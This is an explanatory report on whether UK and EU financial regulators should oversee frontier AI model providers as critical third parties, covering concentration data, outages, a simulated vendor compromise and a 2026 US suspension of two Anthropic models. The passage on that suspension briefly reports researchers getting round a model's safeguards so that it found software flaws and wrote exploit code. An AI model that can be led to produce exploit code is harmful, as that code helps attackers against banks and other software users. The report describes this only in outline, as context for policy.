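# Financial regulators and frontier AI models: treating model providers as critical third parties

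## What critical third-party oversight is and why it reaches technology suppliers

Critical third-party oversight is when financial regulators directly supervise companies that supply services on which much of the financial system depends, but are not themselves banks or insurers. Cloud computing companies are the usual example. A bank may keep its customer records and run its payment software on machines owned by Amazon or Microsoft, and hundreds of its competitors may do the same. For a long time, regulators in Europe could oversee these suppliers only through the banks that bought from them. The European Union and the United Kingdom now have laws that let regulators oversee the suppliers directly.

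In the UK, such a supplier is called a critical third party (CTP). The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, designates it because its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The EU counterpart is a critical ICT (information and communication technology) third-party provider (CTPP). Here, "designated provider" means either.

Financial firms now also buy artificial intelligence from outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to the firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier model provider is a company that develops such models and supplies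 them, directly or through a cloud platform.

As of December 2026, the UK's nine designations and the EU's list of November 2025 consist of cloud, data, telecoms and software companies. No company is on either list for developing frontier models. Google and Microsoft develop models, but the authorities designated their cloud businesses.

### How a bank buys technology, and what the rules ask of it

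Banks usually rely on outside suppliers for some of their software and the machines that run it. The supplier runs the service under contract, often on equipment that many customers share, and the bank pays by subscription or by use. The bank keeps its duties to its customers and regulators, so regulators have long treated outsourcing as a risk for the bank to manage, from before the contract is signed until after it ends.

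The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued new guidelines in September 2026 that follow this pattern. As Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes, the bank investigates the supplier before signing a contract, which has to address subcontracting and give the bank audit rights. The bank then monitors the supplier, enters the arrangement in a register and, where the service supports a critical or important function, prepares a detailed exit plan. These guidelines cover services other than technology. Technology contracts fall under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has its own rules on supplier risk and requires each financial firm to keep a record of its technology contracts, called a register of information, and report it to the authorities.

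UK rules also require firms to plan for disruption to the services they provide to customers. Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, describes the process in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). A firm first identifies its important business services, such as card payments for a retail bank. For each service, it sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest or most extensive disruption it can accept. It then maps the resources behind the service, including suppliers, and has to show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. The ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption while important services continue is called operational resilience.

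### What firm-by-firm rules miss

Suppose two hundred banks all follow these rules perfectly. Each examines the market, picks the cloud company with the best record, and writes an exit plan that names the second-best. All two hundred then depend on one supplier, and if it failed, they would all turn to the same replacement, which may not have enough capacity for them. This is concentration risk, and it can arise even when each bank's decision is sensible on its own.

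A sector that builds on the same few external models acquires a dependency that individual firms can only partly see and mitigate. Shelby argues that they can do neither, which is slightly too strong. A bank can see its own dependence and pay to keep a fallback ready, but it cannot see how many other firms have made the same choice. It also has little leverage over how a global supplier builds its systems, since even a large bank is one customer among many.

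In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines, retailers and banks suffered outages, and The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025) puts the banking sector's loss at $1.15 billion. Suppliers also cause more routine problems. They caused a third of ICT failures in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That figure does not show how many firms a typical supplier failure hit at once, which regulators need to know to oversee systemic risk.

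Somebody therefore has to compare the firms' separate records. The European authorities do this with the registers of information. The UK has been slower to build an equivalent. Its new rules on reporting incidents and third-party arrangements take effect only on 18 March 2027, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes. The regulators will then be able to use the reports to find further candidates for designation.

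### Where the two regimes come from

The EU adopted DORA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2554) in December 2022, and it has applied directly in every member state since January 2025. It replaced the differing guidance on technology risk that banks, insurers and investment firms had followed, and added a framework for overseeing the most important suppliers, which none of that guidance contained. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) run the framework: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. One of the three takes the lead for each designated provider. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the framework aims to promote sound management of ICT risk by the critical providers. The ESAs published their first list of these providers on 18 November 2025. It has 19 names, including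 Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, IBM and Orange, as reported in National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

The British regime grew out of concern about financial firms' reliance on cloud companies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, had monitored reliance on outside suppliers since 2017 and on cloud companies since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). The government announced its plan in 2022, and Parliament granted the powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which companies to designate as critical third parties, generally on the regulators' recommendation. The regulators then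 oversee those companies jointly: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct and markets.

The regulators consulted on the rules from December 2023 to March 2024 and received 62 responses. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from suppliers. The regulators published the final rules in November 2024, which came into force on 1 January 2025. The rules applied to no suppliers for the next eighteen months because the Treasury had not designated any.

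Parliament's Treasury Committee grew impatient and in January 2026 recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers. In July the Treasury designated only cloud providers, namely Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added five suppliers of data, software and payment technology, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance expands.

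Much of the British regime is still being set up. The regulators have only just asked how they should charge for their oversight, with responses due by 19 January 2027. As part of the consultation, they want figures on relevant income from existing CTPs. Financial News reports that they also want them from companies that think they are likely to be designated next.

### The supply chain of an AI service

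Both regimes developed around cloud computing, where a bank usually knows whose machines it is renting. An AI service can reach a bank through more intermediaries, as it may when a retail bank buys software to sort customer complaints and draft replies.

| Link in the chain | In this example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and data-centre operator | Nvidia; Amazon Web Services | Processors, and the buildings, power and networks they need |
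| Model developer | Anthropic | The Claude models |
| Cloud platform | Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services | Paid access to Claude and to other developers' models |
| Software vendor | A small company that specialises in complaint handling | An application that sends each complaint to the model and shows staff the draft reply |
| Financial firm | The bank | The answer to the customer |

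The bank has signed one contract for this application, with the software vendor, and may never have dealt with Anthropic. Amazon appears twice in the table, and quite possibly also hosts bank systems unrelated to AI. An Amazon outage could then disable the complaints software and those other systems at the same time.

Amazon Web Services is a CTP, but that does not automatically bring the whole supply chain under oversight. The Treasury designates a specific legal entity, and the regulators oversee only its systemic third-party services, those whose failure could threaten the financial system. Cloud hosting for hundreds of banks is easier to classify as systemic than a model inside complaints software. The bank's own duties are simpler to determine. Shelby argues that any AI system supporting a financial service counts as ICT under DORA, and that in the UK the firm must map and test it as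 a resource if an important business service relies on it.

A bank can also buy access directly from the model developer or run a model on its own computers. Whether it can run the model itself depends on access to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as Claude, does not give customers the weights. Instead, their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to the model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud platform's machines and returns the answers. If a customer's access ends, it has no copy of the model to use. Anyone may download an open-weight model, subject to its licence, and run it on any hardware with enough computing power. The developer cannot switch off a copy that a bank already holds, but the bank must provide the hardware and security itself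 or pay someone else to do so.

The same model name can also refer to different versions over time, as developers release new ones and retire old ones. A customer can often stay on a particular version for a while, but otherwise the same request may go to a newer model next month. The bank's results can therefore change even if its own software does not. An altered model still answers promptly and in the expected format, as Shelby points out, so monitoring that checks only for outages will show a healthy service even if the answers have become worse. In the complaints example, the vendor might learn of a new version from the cloud platform, and the bank might learn of it from the vendor or not at all.

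The Bank of England has begun to describe this kind of sharing as a financial stability issue. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank says advances in frontier AI are contributing to deeper interconnections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers".

### Oversight is not authorisation

A bank needs authorisation to take deposits, and authorisation comes with requirements on capital, management and the treatment of customers. A technology company does not need authorisation to sell to banks, and designation as a critical third party (CTP) does not grant it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), which covers the first CTPs, states that the regulators' oversight extends only to the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms.

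The Treasury told Parliament's Treasury Committee, in a letter that HSF Kramer quotes, that designation implies no judgement on whether a supplier's services are good, secure or reliable. A supplier's CTP status is therefore no substitute for a bank's own checks.

Broadly, the supplier has to manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, above all in a major incident. The financial firm remains responsible for choosing the supplier, managing the risk of relying on it and planning for its failure. DORA also leaves financial firms fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they use outside technology. A bank using the complaints software could find this uncomfortable. If the model drafts a reply that misstates a customer's rights and the bank sends it, the bank is responsible, even though two other companies sit between the bank and the developer.

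Such an error may not be a resilience failure in the ordinary sense, since every system was running. Shelby separates rules on whether an AI system is fit to rely on, such as the EU's AI Act, from rules on whether a service survives when something breaks. A model can be accurate, fair and well documented and still be the one component a bank cannot replace, while a model that is always available can give bad advice. The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act for general-purpose models. Sheldon Mills of the FCA has said that the country should review whether models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating as they come to shape people's decisions about money, according to *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026).

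## How much finance depends on the same few models

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The latest results are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The answers are self-reported, and the regulators caution against comparing the years too directly because the respondents and scope have changed between surveys.

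### Bought-in AI at UK firms

Outside companies supplied 17% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026, according to Wraight. Their share of high-materiality systems rose more steeply, from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. In 2024, an externally supplied system was about as likely as an in-house one to be high-materiality, but by 2026 it was about 1.8 times as likely.

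A few firms have a large effect on these percentages. Ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems in the survey, while almost half of the firms had ten systems or fewer. If one very large bank switched from building its systems to buying them, the national figure could change noticeably.

Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Some 77% reported deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. The AI Consortium, a forum in which the Bank and the FCA meet financial and technology companies, discussed this problem in February 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members were examining the vulnerabilities that arise when firms have little visibility of a model's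 design, update schedule and changes in performance. A bank in that position may not be sure which model it has, so it would struggle to find out whether its competitors use the same one.

Some third-party AI doesn't come from a frontier model provider. For example, a vendor's fraud filter may contain only a statistical model trained on past transactions. In 2024, firms reported that 17% of their AI uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. According to DIGIT, generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of systems in 2026. The two surveys used different terms, but the increase is probably too large to be explained by the wording.

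### The largest suppliers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports responses from 118 firms, which regulators asked to list their top three suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data. The three most popular cloud suppliers received 73% of mentions in their category, compared with 44% for the top three model suppliers and 33% for the top three data suppliers. Firms' choice of model suppliers was therefore more varied than their choice of cloud suppliers, but the gap was closing. The top three model suppliers' share had risen from 18% in 2022, while the cloud share had fallen somewhat.

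In 2026 the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers. Because the figure is based on reported relationships, it does not necessarily mean that concentration has risen since 2024.

Shares of mentions can also make a supplier look less widespread than it is. If 100 firms each named three model suppliers they used, and every firm named OpenAI, OpenAI would receive only a third of the mentions. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an international survey led by the University of Cambridge, avoided this problem by counting users. It found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. More than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, so the sample includes many light users.

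Those percentages add up to well over 100 because many firms use models from several developers. Using several would make a firm less dependent on each developer if it could move work between their models. But a bank that uses OpenAI's models to write code and Google's to search documents may have no fallback for either task.

The AI Consortium's workshop on concentration reached a more pessimistic view in June, after its members surveyed their own professional network. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that concentration arises particularly in models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. The survey's sample is weak, but the members included people from HSBC, JP Morgan and Amazon Web Services, who know the market well.

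### The European evidence

ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) has the most detailed figures on suppliers in the EU. ESMA and national authorities surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft was the main provider of AI services for 47% of firms, OpenAI for 20% and Amazon for 8%. Only 8% of the suppliers that firms named were based in the EU.

Portuguese and Maltese firms made up 44% of the survey's sample, only ten firms were German, and at least 63% of the respondents had fewer than 50 employees. Participation was voluntary, and ESMA said the results were not necessarily representative, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. The results may reflect small investment firms better than the banks whose failure would matter most. About 45% of respondents had no AI in use or development, whereas 96% of the large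 firms used it or planned to.

Large firms also developed more of their models in-house, 59% compared with 43% across the whole sample. In generative AI, however, 81% of uses relied on commercial models. Firms often adapted these by connecting them to internal documents or training them further, but they still depended on another company's model. The French markets regulator, the AMF (2026), likewise found that financial institutions mainly use ready-made products from specialised suppliers and depend heavily on them.

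Banks seem to rely less on outside developers for their older uses of AI. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held 13 workshops on how banks use AI to assess credit and detect fraud. Most of the banks had built these models themselves and ran them on cloud companies' machines, using third-party products only selectively. A bank can train a good credit model without outside help because it has its own records of who repaid, but few banks, if any, could train a rival to Claude. Banks are therefore likely to depend more on model developers as generative AI makes up a larger share of the AI they use, even if they keep building their own credit models.

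European supervisors have started to ask what banks would do if a cloud provider or data centre became unavailable at short notice, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Insurance Journal (2026). Some banks choose EU-based suppliers and keep back-up options, according to an ECB newsletter.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of suppliers' squared market shares. If three suppliers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The index is 1 with a single supplier and close to 0 with a very large number of small ones.

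Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 suppliers of equal size. If each customer has one supplier, the index also gives the chance that two customers picked at random from a large market depend on the same one, which here is 38%.

Calculating the index requires every supplier's share, so the top three's combined share gives only a rough estimate. The top three model suppliers had a combined 44% share in 2024. That could mean about 5 effective suppliers if one company had nearly all of the 44%, or about 15 if the three had equal shares and the rest of the market consisted of tiny suppliers.

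ESMA's figures give a closer estimate of between 3.5 and 3.7 effective suppliers of AI services. The squares of the three largest shares (47%, 20% and 8%) add up to 0.27. The remaining suppliers can add at most 0.02, because none of them is larger than Amazon.

The result also depends on what we count. Regulators could weight suppliers by number of contracts, spending or the importance of the systems. A supplier with many small pilot projects would look large by number of contracts but small by importance.

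### Different vendors, same model

Suppose the three suppliers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% are vendors of complaints software, like the one in the earlier example. Each bank buys from one of them. The two largest vendors use the same model, and the third uses one from another developer. Both models run on the same cloud platform.

| Level of the supply chain | Shares | Herfindahl index | Effective suppliers |
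|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendors | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Models | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Cloud platform | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

Combining two suppliers with shares *a* and *b* always raises the index by 2*ab*, which here is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30. If each vendor uses one model, an estimate based on vendors can therefore only understate concentration among the models behind them. If vendors can switch between several models, the calculation is more complicated and the risk of a shared outage may be lower.

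ESMA's figures may also understate how much firms depend on the same models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and office software. If every firm that named Microsoft used an OpenAI model, the two companies' shares would combine to 67%, and the effective number of suppliers would fall from about 3.6 to just over 2. The 67% is an upper limit, because Microsoft also offers other developers' models. The true share lies between OpenAI's reported share and 67%, but firms' answers about their suppliers are not enough to determine it.

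The same doubt applies to second suppliers. In ESMA's survey, 69% of firms listed one, but a firm that lists Microsoft first and OpenAI second may be getting the same model from both.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* record that in October 2025 members listed the use of the same or similar models, "even across different vendors", among the drivers of contagion. In July 2026, Finance Magnates reports, the FCA warned that if many firms rely on the same few models and suppliers, a single fault could affect them all. To measure the overlap, each firm would have to trace its software back to the models it runs on.

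### What the registers of information show

In the EU, the registers of information already record part of this dependence. Every firm uses the same templates to list each technology contract, with the supplier's identification code, the type of service and the business function that relies on it. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also state how easily it could replace that service.

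For those functions the firm also lists the subcontractors that underpin the service and ranks them by position in the supply chain. The authorities can then search all the registers for one company and find that it is a subcontractor to many different vendors. They also use the registers to decide which suppliers to designate.

This works better for cloud companies than for models. The bank with the complaints software will list the software vendor in its register. It has to list Amazon and Anthropic only if it considers complaint handling a critical or important function, and it can list them only if the vendor has told it about them. Thousands of minor uses of the same model could therefore be missing from the registers, even though together they might matter.

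Even a complete list of companies would not identify the models. The Commission's templates in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956 divide technology services into 19 types, including data analysis and software as a service, but none is specific to AI models. Firms do not have to name a model or its version, so an entry for Amazon as a cloud supplier could refer to ordinary hosting or to Claude. Firms also report their registers once a year, while a vendor can change models at any time.

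Open-weight models are even harder to find. A bank that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own computers may have no contract with DeepSeek to record. A flaw in the model would still be present at every bank that uses it.

The AI Consortium's workshop on concentration aims to develop a shared understanding of firms' relationships with AI suppliers, and its members suggested building on the work of the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a UK industry body. Adding the model's name and version to existing records would be a smaller change than creating a new register. Getting vendors to disclose this information and keep it up to date would be the difficult part.

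### Are these uses important enough to matter?

There is good evidence, however, that firms mostly use AI for minor tasks. UK firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. Of the 836 uses in ESMA's survey, 87% were purely internal, such as drafting, translation and writing code. Only ten of the 836 involved algorithmic trading, and three involved high-frequency trading.

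Firms are also cautious with AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or searching the web. Of the firms that completed the full UK survey, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, according to DIGIT. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Financial Times, as cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

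So a model failure today would probably not directly stop payments or trading at most firms, but it is less clear that firms could easily do without the models. High-materiality systems are now a smaller share of a much larger total, at 7%, and Wraight notes that their number has risen since 2024.

Firms also judge materiality by the effect on themselves. The Bank of England's 2024 survey defined it by factors such as the number of customers affected and the potential impact on the firm's solvency. A coding assistant could have low materiality at each of two hundred banks and still matter to the financial system if all of them lost it, or introduced the same fault into their software, in the same week. UK firms have deployed productivity and coding agents more widely than other types.

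Autonomy is also a poor guide to dependence. In the complaints example, staff approve every reply, so the software has almost no autonomy. But if the bank has halved its complaints team since installing the software, the remaining staff could not keep up without it. A better test would be how long the bank could do the work by hand, which neither the materiality ratings nor the autonomy figures measure.

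Some 16% of firms use agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either do so or plan to. Critical third-party dependencies are a high or severe concern for 40% of firms now, and 63% expect them to be within one to three years.

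## When a shared model is interrupted, compromised or withdrawn

A bank can lose access to an outside model because the service breaks down, an attacker gets into the provider's systems, someone disconnects the model as a precaution, or the provider or its home government withdraws it. When many banks use the same model, any of these events can affect all of them at once, a risk that can't be seen in a single bank's failure record.

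### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose ten banks each face a 1% chance per year of a serious technology failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly five banks have one in the same year is 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 0.000000024, where 252 is the number of ways to pick five banks out of ten. Adding the chances for six to ten banks barely changes the total, so five or more banks would have a serious failure in the same year about once in 41 million years.

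If all ten run on one model and fail only when it does, they all fail together once in a hundred years.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.0000024% | 1% |

The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 whether the ten banks use separate models or share one, so a regulator who looked only at averages would see no difference. Failures occur in fewer years with the shared model, but each one affects all ten banks. When one bank's payments stop, its customers may have a card from another bank, but they lose that alternative when all ten stop.

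Most real systems lie between the two cases. Suppose a tenth of each bank's 1% annual risk comes from a shared model and the rest from its own equipment. The shared model fails about once in a thousand years. Five or more banks fail together about as often, because independent failures almost never hit that many banks at once. Even a small shared component can therefore account for nearly all the risk of a mass failure.

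A large provider may also be more reliable than the systems it replaces, which is a good argument for sharing. If the shared model had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, instead of 1% for each bank's own system, it would fail about once in a thousand years and affect all ten banks at once. Separate systems would fail about 100 times over the same period. Sharing would then be worse only if the one joint failure did more harm than a hundred separate ones. That is plausible for a long stoppage in payments, but much less so for software that drafts replies to complaints.

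### Outages

An outage often starts with a faulty change at the provider. Requests to the model return errors or no answer, and customers' software may automatically resend them, which adds to the load. At the bank with the complaints software, staff would have to write replies themselves while a backlog grew. A bank that uses a model to screen payments for fraud would have to choose between holding payments back and letting them through unchecked.

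OpenAI has had several long outages. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the API were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. The company traced the problem to a new monitoring service that overloaded the systems managing its servers. Engineers needed those same systems to remove the monitoring service, which delayed the repair. On 10 June 2025, errors lasted more than ten hours after a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. A service with 99.9% uptime can be down for at most 8.8 hours a year, so the June incident alone would have exceeded that limit.

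On 20 October 2025, a fault in the automated management of internet addresses for an Amazon database service in Virginia disrupted Amazon Web Services for about 15 hours. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using online banking, and users of the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood also had problems. The AI search company Perplexity went offline.

The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee responded by asking ministers why they had not designated Amazon as a critical third party, and they designated it nine months later. The known harm to finance was mostly blocked access and delayed transactions. Much less is publicly known about what banks lost in the OpenAI outages, perhaps because few banks then relied on a model for anything urgent.

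### A compromised provider

An attacker who gets into a provider's systems could stop the service, steal the data that customers have sent, or tamper with the model. Tampering may be the hardest to deal with because the service keeps answering. Once the provider discovers it, a bank has to disconnect the model and also decide which of its earlier outputs to recheck, such as fraud alerts it dismissed or code it wrote. (A model can also give many firms the same wrong answer without any attacker, which is a separate problem.)

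*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how a compromise of this kind might spread through a banking system. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The simulation has 60 AI vendors and 220 invented banks (13 very large, 75 regional and 132 small). Each bank uses 11 vendors on average, and the most popular vendor serves 194 banks. The banks have 1,400 financial exposures to one another.

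Each run begins with a compromised vendor and covers up to 30 days. The same steps repeat throughout:

1. A compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each other vendor with which it shares a customer, and an 18% chance of recovering.
2. Banks that use a compromised vendor may become impaired, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance depends on how much they use the vendor and how much they rely on AI, and each hit adds between 0.10 and 0.35.
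3. A bank whose impairment reaches 0.40 passes losses to the banks exposed to it. A bank defaults when the losses it receives exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

| Vendors compromised at the start | Banks impaired at the peak (mean) | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of low importance | 12 | About zero |
| Ten of low importance | 27 | About zero |
| One of middling importance | 71 | $194 billion |
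| One of top importance | 128 | $1.6 trillion |
| One of top importance, with patches taking twice as long | 152 | $2.3 trillion |
| Two of top importance | 187 | $3.0 trillion |

On average, about eight banks defaulted after a top vendor was compromised. The mean loss was about eight times that for a middling vendor, although the top vendors' importance scores were only about three times as high. Leytes attributes the difference to the very large banks among the top vendors' additional customers.

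The dollar figures deserve little weight, for reasons beyond the invented data. The first is that the simulation spreads infection between vendors because they share customers. A vendor shares customers with about 41 others, so if no others were infected yet, it would infect 0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18, or about 23, before recovering. Starting from one top vendor, the infection reached 43 of the 60 at its peak. But an attacker who breaks into Anthropic does not gain access to OpenAI just because one bank buys from both. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks would instead spread through shared code and identity systems.

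The second is the spread between banks. If a bank has an impairment of 0.40, each bank exposed to it loses 22% of that exposure (0.40 × 0.55). In reality, a bank whose fraud software has stopped working can usually still repay its loans. The published algorithm also has no step in which a bank recovers, for example by switching to manual work. The simulation treats an outage, a tampered model and a data theft as the same kind of impairment, even though a bank would notice an outage within minutes and might miss tampering for weeks.

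The comparison between small and large vendors is still useful. Ten small vendors impaired about a fifth as many banks as one large vendor did, which is consistent with a shared vendor being a common cause of impairment. Supervisors could run a similar exercise with real data from the registers of information, preferably after replacing the assumptions about how vendors infect one another and how banks pass on losses. Leytes warns against reading any of the current figures as a forecast for a real institution.

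### Precautionary shutdown

A provider that finds signs of an intruder may not know how far the intruder got. Keeping the service running could expose every customer, so the provider may take it offline while it investigates. A bank can also cut its own connection. In either case, the bank loses access to a model that may be undamaged, and nobody can say for how long, because that depends on what the investigation finds. Before reconnecting, each bank may want its own evidence that the restored service is safe.

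The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 discusses such shutdowns as part of a wider concern about cyber risk. Frontier models have become much better at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its usual rate. Firms have to test and install such fixes, and rushing can cause outages, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

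The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised the same problem in June. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the Board said that institutions facing too many critical patches at once may have to choose between leaving themselves exposed and cutting back on tests.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee set out three scenarios for how this could develop:

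- **Defenders stay ahead.** Firms and their suppliers find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They still face constant patching and some outages from the patches themselves. If they come to rely on a handful of frontier AI providers for their defences, that creates a new concentration risk.
- **Correlated disruption at shared suppliers.** Large firms defend themselves well, but smaller suppliers, common software and sectors such as telecoms remain weak. An attack on one supplier, or its decision to shut down as a precaution, disrupts several financial institutions at once.
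- **Attackers get ahead.** Models improve quickly, malicious actors gain access to them, and the backlog of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply. Attackers could exploit the same flaw at many firms, and suppliers might be unable to help all their customers at the same time. Disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement.

The second scenario matters most for critical third-party (CTP) oversight because its weak points are shared suppliers. Some of these suppliers are small and may not be designated. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, concluded that a supplier can matter whether or not it has CTP status.

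The Bank of England attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It also notes that the tests in which models carried out multi-stage attacks had no active defenders, so they do not prove that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank. In all three scenarios, frontier AI is mainly a tool for attacking or defending other software, and the supplier that shuts down could as easily be a telecoms company as a model developer. The scenarios therefore support overseeing shared suppliers in general more than overseeing model developers in particular, except for the point about relying on those developers for defence.

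The Bank plans to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and expects to give more weight to disruption that affects many firms at once. It is also considering whether some systems should have stronger recovery options, such as a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum service.

### Withdrawal: the June 2026 case

Developers routinely retire old models, usually with notice, but a government order can take effect immediately. Anthropic received such an order in June 2026, three days after it released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

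On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time (10:21pm in London), according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

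The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but outside experts also considered the response excessive. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read the Amazon report, said the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that the order took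 good defensive tools away while rivals were advancing quickly.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a small group of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had agreed to conditions. These included proactively detecting and addressing security problems, according to DW's account of a letter from the Commerce Secretary. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but only on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer, as did Mythos 5's international partners.

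A bank that bought Fable 5 directly therefore lost access for nearly three weeks, and a bank that bought it through a cloud platform lost access for longer. The interruption was far longer than the OpenAI and Amazon outages. It was also unrelated to the reliability of the provider's equipment, so a bank could not have estimated its likelihood from past uptime.

The service was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A bank that had tested Fable 5 for writing code before 12 June would have had good reason to retest it in July.

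### What British and European financial firms lost

British banks probably lost little access to Mythos because they had struggled to get any. On 29 May, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said they still could not use it to check their systems for weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. He said Anthropic was willing to provide it on a trial basis, but the plan was held up in a process with the US administration. If that was still true two weeks later, the June order prolonged their existing wait. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

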